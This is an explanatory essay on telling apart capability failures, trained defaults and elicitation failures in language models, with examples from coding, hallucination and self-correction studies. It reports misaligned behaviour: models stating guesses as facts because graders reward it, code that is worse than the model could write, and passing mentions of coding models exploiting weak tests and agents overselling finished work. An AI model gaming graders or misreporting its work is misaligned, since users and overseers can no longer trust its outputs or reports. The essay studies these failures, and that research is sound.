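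A flaw that appears in only some samples could also come from a weak habit. The direction of the errors can help distinguish a habit from unreliability, because an unreliable programmer would probably leave out some necessary checks and add some needless ones, while one with a bad habit would mostly leave out necessary ones.

Consistent failure can hide a model's ability to do a task. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) distinguish "committed" failures, where a model settles on a wrong path early, from those where it stays uncertain throughout. Their predictions about how uncertainty would develop held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and problem set. A committed model can give the same wrong answer across many samples, and this agreement looks like well-founded confidence.

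*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives an extreme example from one small model, Qwen3-8B. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and a large reasoning budget hardly helped. In one response it briefly mentioned where the car was, then moved on. More samples of the same prompt would not show whether the model was unable to use that fact or was just defaulting to the usual advice about short trips.

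### When production outruns recognition

A model may instead be better at producing work than at judging it. West, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models trained to reproduce expert work can learn to produce it without a matching ability to understand it. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce answers, choose the right answer from several candidates, and answer questions about their own text. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing them. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then said the story mentioned only one design. On a summarization task, it picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

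The paradox compares models with people, not a model's two scores with each other. In the image tests, the models chose more accurately than they generated, but West and colleagues still counted this as support because people chose more accurately than the models. A model can therefore fit the paradox and still recognize more flaws than it avoids. The work does challenge the assumption that a model must understand whatever it can write. People usually learn to judge expert work before they can produce it, but a model's training doesn't guarantee that order.

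Later tests have found that models sometimes learn to recognize a right answer before they can produce it, and sometimes the reverse. When Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, recognition came first. But when further training replaced a fact with an updated one, the models correctly stated only the new answer while still wrongly confirming the old one as well.

### Why not at least flag it?

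A model that can't avoid a flaw might still be able to mention it. Once it has written a function, the whole text is in its context, just as it would be in a review. It then only has to add a comment, without foreseeing the flaw or finding a better solution. Showing a full capability failure therefore requires evidence that the model can't flag the flaw either. One test is to ask for a list of weaknesses after every program, without saying whether there are any. If the model lists the faults that it finds in a separate review, it is at most unable to avoid them.

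Even a weak model that can't answer a question correctly can sometimes flag the problem rather than present a false answer as true. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, declined most questions about thinly documented facts, on which its accuracy was close to zero. They think OpenAI probably trained it to do so.

The objection fails when the check takes more computation than the output allows. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, under standard assumptions, a transformer (the usual kind of language model) can't solve in a single step large problems that involve tracing connections. If the model must answer only "yes" or "no" without reasoning first, it can't check its answer or add a warning. Allowing "unsure" would help only if the model could tell when to use it.

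Flagging is also difficult if the model recognizes a fault only when asked about it. It would then have to check each piece of work for a long list of possible faults, and might run out of space before reaching the right one. Neither difficulty fits the overflow case well, because the models found most of the faults in a general review, and a comment saying that nothing limits n takes only a few tokens.

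## The case that training made the flawed output the default

A model that omits a warning that would have taken only a few tokens may be able to give the warning but not do so by default. As in Leike's call-centre example, the main difficulty is proving that the model had the ability.

### The Codex test

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and applied it to Codex, which OpenAI had trained on public code. They call a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when B. The last condition excludes cases where the model can't tell which output the user wants. For example, a teacher might want a buggy program as an exercise, and a model that can't tell this request from an ordinary one could give buggy code to someone who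 wanted working code.

An ability counts even if the model doesn't normally show it, and Chen and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence for one. The first is getting the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, editing the model's internals, or using another technique that draws on an existing ability rather than adding one. The second is showing that the model can do another task that requires the ability. For example, a model that can add three-digit numbers should be able to add single digits.

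Because a reworded prompt is enough to prove that the model is capable, the test alone can't show whether a failure came from poor prompting or from a trained default.

The word "intent" is weaker here than it sounds. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent a language model has intentions, and they put "trying" in quotation marks when they describe Codex as trying to continue the prompt rather than to help. A disposition failure likewise requires no intention or inner conflict. The term describes which output is more probable. The model need not have composed the sound version and rejected it, or detected the flaw while writing.

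### Prompts with bugs in them

Chen and colleagues wrote solutions to 30 programming problems, each with a subtle bug such as an off-by-one error. They then gave Codex 158 problems under several conditions. Some prompts began with three correct solutions to other problems, some with three buggy ones, and some with none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the difference was greater for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

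The correct examples show that Codex could write better code. The evidence for the other condition is weaker, because Chen and colleagues didn't test their assumption that they could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction. The assumption is plausible for a fixed sentence, but detecting an instruction is easier than acting on it.

Chen and colleagues worried mainly that they had found a robustness failure. If buggy examples were unlike anything in the training data, a prompt containing them might have left the model unable to write good code, which would be a capability failure. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since public code contains plenty of bugs and they had chosen common kinds.

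A later experiment produced a much larger drop, but its cause is harder to identify. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the bug inside the function that the model had to finish. They took the first part of a correct solution and reversed one operator, for example by changing a plus to a minus. Four code-completion models passed all the tests on 41.1 to 54.9 per cent of attempts with the original fragment, but on 0.5 to 3.1 per cent with the altered one.

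Much of this drop is little evidence of disposition, because a sound fragment supplies part of the answer and any programmer would do worse without it. A fairer baseline is the 3.9 to 9.3 per cent that the models achieved with no fragment. They did worse than that with the altered fragment, but a model that can only add text can't delete the faulty line and has to work around it. Dinh and colleagues accept that this may be difficult or even impossible. It is possible in one of their examples, a function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The altered line subtracts each transaction instead of adding it, so the running total has the wrong sign, and the function would work if the next line checked for a total above zero. The model changed its continuation in response to the altered line, but the result was still wrong.

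That example looks like inability, but in 90 per cent of the cases the best-performing model's usual continuations stayed the same, as if the line were correct. Dinh and colleagues suggest that the model either was insensitive to so small a change, which would be a capability failure, or fell back on common patterns from its training data, which would be a disposition failure.

Dinh and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a different workflow. They located the most suspicious line by comparing each token with the one a model assigned the highest probability, then had the model InCoder-6B rewrite that line before completion. InCoder-6B's own completions then passed 16.4 per cent of the time, up from 1.0 per cent. Its weights stayed the same, so this part of its failure was an elicitation failure.

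The Codex result favours the disposition explanation more clearly than Dinh's does. The buggy examples shown to Codex were finished functions, and nothing in them prevented the model from writing the next one correctly. Dinh's result fits a capability failure at least as well as it fits a disposition.

### Counting how often a model does worse than it could

In 2021 Beth Barnes, a co-author of the Codex paper, proposed turning the test into a regular measurement of how often a model obviously does worse than it could. Trained contractors would judge its outputs against a list of what similar models can do. Barnes thought that the largest models of the time could say "I don't know" and could tell common misconceptions from the correct answers to well-known questions, but couldn't do mental arithmetic with more than a few digits. So repeating a misconception would count as misalignment, but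 getting a long sum wrong would not.

Barnes would also count cases where a reworded prompt improves the output without giving information that would help a person. This rule helps separate trained defaults from poor prompting. A warning that a file will come from strangers would help a human programmer too, so an improvement after that warning would not count. Correct solutions to unrelated problems would tell that programmer almost nothing about the next problem, so Codex's improvement after seeing them points to its defaults.

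One version of the proposal would almost directly measure the gap between recognizing flaws and producing them. Researchers would fine-tune a model on a small set of human verdicts about whether outputs met the user's intent, then count how often the model produces outputs that it classifies as failures. They would need to correct the count for false alarms.

Critics of the definition objected that users want many things at once. A programmer wants code that works but is also short, clear and elegant. Failing on one of these doesn't prove misalignment, because the model may have done as well as it could on all of them together. A defender conceded that the definition assumes all else is equal, and suggested taking A to be the best answer by the user's own standards. The objection is weak for a one-line overflow check, which adds almost no length. It matters more when the safe version is slow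 or long, or when a warning makes an answer less useful.

Another objection is that success at a second task, Y, can't prove that a model has ability X. Nobody can show from outside that the model needs X to do Y, because it may do Y by a route that doesn't involve X in a separable form. This affects any argument from recognition. A model that finds unchecked multiplications may have learned only that reviewers complain about a multiplication inside `malloc`, so it may not understand overflow or be able to guard against it. The reply to this objection granted that the inference needs assumptions about the model's internals. It also raised the possibility that a model could use some knowledge in planning while no prompt or fine-tuning could bring that knowledge into its answers. Recognition is therefore weaker evidence of ability than getting the model to write the check with a prompt or a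 little training.

### Learning to reproduce flawed text

Pre-training can create a flawed default without anyone rewarding the flaw as such. Suppose that 95 per cent of the programs in the training data that allocate memory in a certain way omit the check. Pre-training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model omits the check with probability p, its average penalty is

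−0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.95. A model that nearly always wrote the check would predict its data much worse, however well it understood overflow. If the surrounding code shows that its author is careful, the best prediction changes, and a good model will follow it in either direction. That would explain why the larger Codex models suffered more from buggy examples: they may have been better at inferring what kind of code they were continuing.

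Sampling can then exaggerate the habit. Developers often run models at a low "temperature", a setting T that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Chen and colleagues used T = 0.2. If one token decides between the flawed and sound versions, and the model gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, this setting raises the odds of the flawed version to (70/30)^5, or about 69 to 1. The flaw then appears in almost 99 per cent of samples. A researcher who saw only those samples could easily mistake a moderate habit for an inability. Sampling again at T = 1 would correct the mistake, because about 30 per cent of the samples would be sound.

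In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) looked for tasks on which larger models do worse, and attributed one of their 11 prize-winning examples to models imitating human mistakes. In that task, the model reads that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It must say whether it follows that John has no pet. The conclusion does follow, but people often get this form of argument wrong. In most model families, small models almost always accepted the conclusion and large ones almost never did.

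This is only suggestive evidence of imitation. The right answer to every question was "yes", so a growing bias towards "no" would have produced the same scores. GPT-4 also answered nearly all of them correctly. McKenzie and colleagues found several such reversals and warn that trends in smaller models may not continue, so the Codex trend may not hold for current systems.

Imitation also doesn't fully explain why a fault persists, because later training removes some of the faults that models pick up from text, including many common misconceptions. A fault may survive because later training never tested for it, as with overflow checks that no test covers, or because later training rewarded it.

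### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how models are rewarded for the fault of stating guesses as facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Not knowing a person's birthday is a capability failure. Kalai and colleagues prove that even error-free training data leads to such failures when facts follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has just finished pre-training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities match its data reasonably well, and it doesn't apply to a model that later training has taught to decline. Giving a date instead of saying "I don't know" therefore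 needs a separate explanation, and Kalai and colleagues attribute it to the way people grade models.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." If a model has probability p of being right, a guess gets p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Guessing someone's birthday at random, for example, gets an average of 1/365 of a point.

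Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore beats "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for answering at several penalties.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
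|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Benchmark scores are not themselves a training signal, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) says that developers effectively optimize them when they choose data, architectures and training methods. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions, even though o4-mini was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It answered almost everything, while GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer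 errors.

They also tried a simple remedy on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. The drop in errors means that the models could detect some of their own guesses, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. The same incentive could exist wherever a grader rewards the appearance of success, as when coding models exploit weak tests or agents oversell finished work.

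Training experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes models' confidence less accurate and leads them to give more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. They had models state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward as a penalty. This score is (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. Its average is lowest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, so the reward encourages models to state their confidence honestly. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging the threshold rule evenly over all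 values of t produces a reward of the same form as Damani's.

### Whether models can tell which answers to withhold

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that current models can decline when they are likely to be wrong and answer otherwise. If current models can't, a bad incentive is not the whole explanation, because correcting it would not produce this behaviour. A model can estimate correctly that it is right 75 per cent of the time without being able to identify which answers are wrong. In the studies they review, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model for which this chance was 0.71 and 25 per cent of answers were wrong. Reducing the errors to 5 per cent meant also withholding 52 per cent of its right answers.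 When the chance was 0.85, about 28 per cent of right answers still had to be withheld.

Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training models to confess deliberate safety violations worked, but did not carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that hallucinations are "not merely behavioral bugs".

Their argument limits the incentive explanation without refuting it. In signal detection theory, grading affects the criterion, which here is how confident a model must be to answer rather than decline. Yona's figures concern sensitivity, or how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If right and wrong answers have equally spread confidence scores, 0.71 corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.8, which is poor but well above zero. Training that rewards guessing can explain why a model answers nearly everything, but a more cautious model would still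 lose many right answers because its sensitivity is limited. Yona and colleagues say that developers are often unwilling to accept that loss.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. This lets a researcher check whether a model can change, on request, how confident it must be before it answers. When they did this, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy too, presumably because it now guessed when wrong answers carried no penalty. That part of its caution depended on the request. Training a model to respond to stated penalties can be harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds, and proposes a new one.

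Instead of declining or guessing confidently, a model could give its answer and say how likely it would be to answer differently if asked again, as Yona and colleagues propose. The model could do this without knowing the truth, but it would have to track its own consistency. They consider this feasible in principle, although current models do it poorly. DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty was visible from outside because it gave three different birthdays. It could have flagged the date as a guess without knowing the right one, provided that it could detect within a single reply the inconsistency that appeared across all three.

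## The case that the model was not asked in the right way

Asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday three times showed that it was guessing, which a single reply would not have shown. A different request or workflow may likewise get a model to avoid or mention a flaw that it normally leaves in without comment. If so, the failure would be one of elicitation.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have a similar problem with people, who often know more than they show. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Memory, attention and slips also affect performance. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim".

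*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines and describes two cases, one in babies and one in chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they do know about gravity and that poor motor control hides it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. When researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead, he learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Getting around the physical obstacle revealed hidden knowledge in the babies but no grammar in Nim, so we shouldn't assume that a failing model has a hidden ability until a better request has brought it out.

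Psychologists call such obstacles task demands, meaning difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied them in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a pattern of digits. They scored what each model wrote, and separately checked which of several fixed answers the model gave the highest probability. The models did better with fixed answers, and in most model families the advantage was greater for smaller models. Reviewing an answer has a similar advantage over producing one, because the model only has to choose a verdict. In *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models represent the past, all the reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers when these reappeared as multiple-choice options.

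Testing a model on a choice between fixed answers can also make it look better than it is. Suppose that, on a trick question, a model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent, the tempting wrong answer 1 per cent, and other wrong answers the remaining 97 per cent. It passes a test that compares only the first two, but it would write the right answer about once in 50 attempts. Hu and Frank found something like this in small models, which were slightly more likely to write the right answer than the tempting one but much more likely to write something else. So a model that chooses well between options won't necessarily write better answers when given a better request.

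### Questions that have no valid answer

Objecting to a flawed question is one of the easiest outputs for a model to produce, since it doesn't have to find a solution. If a model still answers such questions as if they were sound, how it was asked is a plausible cause. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, by Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, tests this with a collection called FaultyScience.

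About 100 undergraduate and graduate students supplied science questions containing natural errors, such as a false premise, a contradiction or a missing condition. The researchers removed questions that weren't scientific or had obvious faults. Two annotators then independently judged whether each remaining question was impossible to answer as written. Both judged 2,610 questions impossible, but only one did for another 13,198, so many of these flaws are debatable. The test set contains 1,000 of the questions that both judged impossible, with 125 from each of eight disciplines.

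Ahn and colleagues gave four models every test question with three different prompts. The first prompt only asked for an answer. The second also asked the model to describe any problems with the question that prevented an answer. The third asked the model to analyse the question and say whether it "has an issue (Yes or No) that prevents a valid answer", and why. The table gives the percentage of questions in which each model recognized a flaw.

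| Prompt | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10.2 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 34.9 |
| With a hint | 27.8 | 24.5 | 40.1 | 48.6 |
| Asked whether there is an issue | 75.2 | 90.8 | 95.0 | 88.1 |

The hint explicitly allowed the models to object. If they had answered only because the prompt seemed to demand an answer, this permission should have closed most of the gap, but Llama 3.3 still missed three-quarters of the flaws. The third prompt also made checking the question the task.

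Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 objected to a question when asked about issues but not when asked to answer it. In about 35 per cent, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without considering whether the situation was possible. One question describes a combined deck with 543 club cards, from which Jake holds 561 and then returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93, although the deck would have held −18 club cards before Jake returned any. In about 25 per cent, it answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest. In about 12 per cent, it gave a useful-sounding reply instead of saying that the question was broken. Ahn and colleagues attribute this last pattern to a preference for being helpful, which would make it a disposition failure.

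The size of the gap is hard to interpret, partly because the test contained no sound questions. Qwen2.5-72B's sensitivity (d') would be about 3.3 if it also found an issue in 5 per cent of sound questions, but only 0.8 if it found one in 80 per cent. A high false-alarm rate is quite possible, since GPT-4o rejected many correct programs when Jin and Chen asked it to explain and fix any fault. The only clue comes from a model that Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers and diagnoses. It gave a diagnosis instead of an answer for about 13 per cent of questions from an ordinary test of causal judgment and for none from a set of hard science questions, but this is weak evidence about the original models.

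The scoring was also stricter for the plain request. A reply passed only if it recognized the fault and didn't go on to answer a corrected version of the question. When asked directly about issues, a model could get credit even if its reason was poor. One question calls the folded rock layers where geologists look for oil "synclines", but the usual oil traps are upward folds, called anticlines. When asked about issues, GPT-4 didn't mention this error and complained that the question was incoherent and ungrammatical. The paper still uses the case as an example of recognition.

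These four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones behave very differently. When Yang and Wang gave 14 models their 30 impossible mechanics problems without warning that any might be flawed, GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Claude Haiku 4.5 two. Each problem had a valid twin, which the models rarely rejected. The exception was the open model gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 valid problems and 10 flawed ones, always on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The best current models therefore object to this kind of flaw without being specifically asked, although the option of reporting "cannot solve" was a slight hint.

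A better request would not have fixed all the failures of the weaker models either. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only three of the flawed problems. In 14 of the 30, it ran a check that should have exposed the flaw and then drew the wrong conclusion. Telling it to check would have been little use in those cases, because it had already checked.

### Errors in a model's own reply

A review prompt usually presents the work as something that already exists, often as someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui tested how much this matters by giving models the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question, such as 1 + 1, and the wrong answer, 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui inserts the wrong answer into the model's reply as if the model had written it, then has the model continue from there. If the model corrects the error in the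 user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

Tsui ran this on 14 open models that don't reason before answering. The material was 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error planted in the solution, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from model-written solutions. The "self-correction blind spot" is

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when the error is the user's).

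On the school problems, the models averaged 88.1 per cent accuracy when the error was in the user's message and 18.3 per cent when it was in their own reply. The blind spot, meaning the relative drop in accuracy, is therefore 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79 per cent. The mean blind spot across all the models and problem sets was 64.5 per cent.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised success on the school problems from 18.3 to 79.6 per cent and shrank the blind spot by 89.3 per cent over all three sets. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. The effect is especially clear in Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a stage of written reasoning. With reasoning off, the model recovered from 4.5 per cent of the inserted errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3 per cent, and turning reasoning on instead raised it to 89.4 per cent. The weights were the same in all three cases, so this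 fits the definition of an elicitation failure very closely.

The inserted errors are artificial, however. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had really made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if the user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model could have caught. For the other 90 per cent or so, there is no evidence that the model could have corrected them, and inability is at least as likely an explanation. The 64.5 per cent figure shows that the blind spot exists, but it doesn't measure how often a model in ordinary use overlooks an error it could have corrected.

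Context also explains some of the difference. A user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 seems to invite correction, while a model that has just stated its own answer has reached a natural place to stop. Adding "Wait" removes that stopping point and hints that something is wrong. The reported gains all start from wrong answers, and the same word might sometimes lead a model to abandon a right one. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, probably because they often write "Wait" or something similar unprompted.

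### An instruction to listen

People who are upset often want someone to listen, so a reply that immediately offers solutions is flawed even if the advice is good. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used a language model to score other models from 1 to 10 on holding back advice in simulated conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, although its average over nine qualities was nearly the same.

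Huang and colleagues then repeated 30 conversations with one extra instruction, to reflect and validate the user's feelings and not advise unless asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's normal level. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75, which could be chance. It already held back most of the time, so it had less to gain. The size of GPT-5's improvement depends on the judge. When two models from other developers scored the same GPT-5 replies, its gains were 1.67 and 1.50 points, less than half the original figure but still clearly above zero.

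Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's restraint was suppressed rather than lost, because one instruction could hardly restore a lost ability. This is convincing for withholding advice, but that is easy. It is harder to tell which users want to be heard and which want help, and the instruction largely removed the need to do so. A model that never offered advice could score well on restraint without being able to tell them apart. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 could behave as the user wanted once told how, but not whether it could have worked this out from the conversation.

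### Is needing a special request itself a bad default?

Nearly everyone who asks an impossible question would want to know that it is impossible. If a model tells them only when they ask whether it is, calling this an elicitation failure arguably blames the user for the developer's mistake. On this view, the better prompts show only that the model has the ability, and the failure should be classified as one of disposition.

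Some evidence suggests that changing the model can achieve part of what changing the prompt does. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in data that developers use for fine-tuning. The typical example in the ordinary sets contained none, while the typical example in two large sets of reasoning data contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Almost none of the examples were about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than the mathematics it needed. Huang and colleagues report that the later GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 points of restraint without the extra instruction.

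Barnes's rule, that a rewording counts against a model only if it wouldn't also help a person, gives mixed results here. Students would find more flaws if an examiner told them that a question might be faulty, so the FaultyScience prompts gave real help. "Wait" adds no facts about the problem, though it would make a person look again. The instruction about advice states what the user wants, but a good listener could often have guessed it.

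A request can be ambiguous about whether the user wants any checking. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school word problems that lacked a fact needed for the answer. In one example, when the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't work out Jones's total in dollars because the problem gave no prices. When the premise was instead that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model answered $42, although the original problem didn't mention that price either. Across four open models, a usable premise reduced the rate of objections by 8 to 30 percentage points.

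Madiraju points out that the prompt didn't ask the models to reject new premises, and that in ordinary conversation it is cooperative to accept what the other person has just said. The $42 is a correct answer to "if they cost $3 each, what is the total?" A similar defence applies to some FaultyScience questions. In one, the student wrongly says that quenching is the same as tempering, then asks how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. The question about enthalpy doesn't depend on the false claim, so GPT-4's straightforward answer may have been what the student wanted.

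But this defence justifies answering the question better than it justifies failing to mention the mistake in it. GPT-4 could have explained enthalpy and added that quenching and tempering are different processes, which would have helped both a student who wanted the explanation and one who had confused the terms. The defence also fails when a model misstates where a premise came from. In a reading test, some of Madiraju's models wrote that the passage contained a fact that only the question had supplied, which is false however the request is interpreted.

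Asking for a check every time can also make performance worse. Madiraju told one small model, Gemma-4-E2B, to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8 to 39.2 per cent, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30 to 5 per cent. This was one prompt on one model, and a stronger model might do better, but the result shows that a request to check can itself be a task demand.

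As a next step, Madiraju proposes an experiment that could remove the ambiguity by stating in the prompt that answers must rest only on the original problem. If the model then refused to use the invented price, it would have been following a reasonable reading of the first request. If it still answered $42, the wording of the request could no longer explain the error.

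## Evidence from code

Some of these questions are easier to settle with code, because researchers can run a program to see whether it works, attack it to see whether it is secure, and ask the model that wrote it to review it.

### Flaws that models write and then find

Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 requests each and scanned the resulting 3,500 programs with COBALT, a tool from the company they founded. COBALT reported at least one vulnerability in 55.8 per cent of the programs. The rate ranged from 48.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4 per cent for GPT-4o. Across task types, it ranged from 25 per cent for cryptography to 87 per cent for integer arithmetic.

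COBALT first looks for a suspicious pattern, such as a multiplication inside `malloc` with no check before it. It then uses a theorem prover to find a value that would make the multiplication overflow. Blain and Noiseux call the 1,055 findings that the prover confirmed "formally proven exploitable", which claims more than the method shows. By their description, the prover can use any 32-bit number, and some of those numbers will always cause an overflow. The proof shows that the multiplication can overflow, but not that a real file could supply such a number to the program. Blain and Noiseux did trigger real faults in six of the seven programs they picked for testing.

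The percentage also depends on COBALT's standard. COBALT flagged 64.8 per cent of a separate set of 250 programs, while two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6 per cent. Blain and Noiseux attribute the difference to the scanners' inability to reason about arithmetic, but a stricter standard would also produce a large difference. Evidence gathered without COBALT also shows the omission. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or crashed, and report that the code often lacked basic input and memory-safety checks. They studied only failing programs, mostly from small or older models, so their work doesn't show how common the omission is in working code.

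The review test used the set of 250 programs, which five models wrote in answer to 50 requests. The prover confirmed flaws in 90 of them. One review timed out, and the models identified 70 of the remaining 89 flawed programs, or 78.7 per cent. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o flagged 12 of 18. The paper's abstract contrasts the 78.7 per cent with the 55.8 per cent of programs that were vulnerable in a different set. Subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless, because the first is a share of flawed programs and the second is a share of all programs.

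The false-alarm rate is unknown, because the review test left out the 88 programs in which COBALT had found nothing wrong. The models' sensitivity (d') would be about 1.6 if they had flagged 20 per cent of those programs, but only about 0.3 if they had flagged 70 per cent. False alarms are a serious problem in this field. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to argue against the finding, all endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library.

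Blain and Noiseux also told the models to produce runnable code "without additional commentary", so a model that noticed the missing check had little opportunity to mention it. The study tests whether models avoid flaws, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would flag them.

### Why the instruction barely helped

On the same 50 requests, Blain and Noiseux's security instruction reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent, a drop of ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points and Llama 3.3 got worse by 2. Memory-allocation flaws hardly changed in any model.

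A trained habit would explain this, but so would a failure to notice where the rule applies. The instruction mentioned integer overflow, but the model still had to recognize that calculating the size of a memory block involves a multiplication that can overflow.

Someone could test whether the model failed to notice the problem by asking it to add a check on the allocation size before the call to `malloc`. If the model then wrote the check correctly, its difficulty would be in finding where a check is needed.

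The sampling may also have hidden an improvement. Blain and Noiseux ran the models at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable next token. An instruction that raised the probability of starting a check from 5 to 45 per cent would not have changed the output.

The models tested were also not the strongest of their time. Blain and Noiseux left Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to future work and expected them to show the same pattern.

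### Knowing a rule and applying it

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a June 2026 systematization of research on secure code generation, separate knowledge of security rules from their use. Their framework has three layers:

- **Knowledge:** models answer 6,382 fixed-answer questions about 456 rules from standard secure-coding guides. One question describes a function that only auditors may run and asks whether it applies access control.
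- **Actuation:** models write programs, which then face tests of whether they work and whether specific attacks succeed. CWEval has 119 short tasks, and BaxBench has 392 tasks that each require the server side of a web application.
- **Gap:** language-model judges check whether each working program contains the defence that the rules call for.

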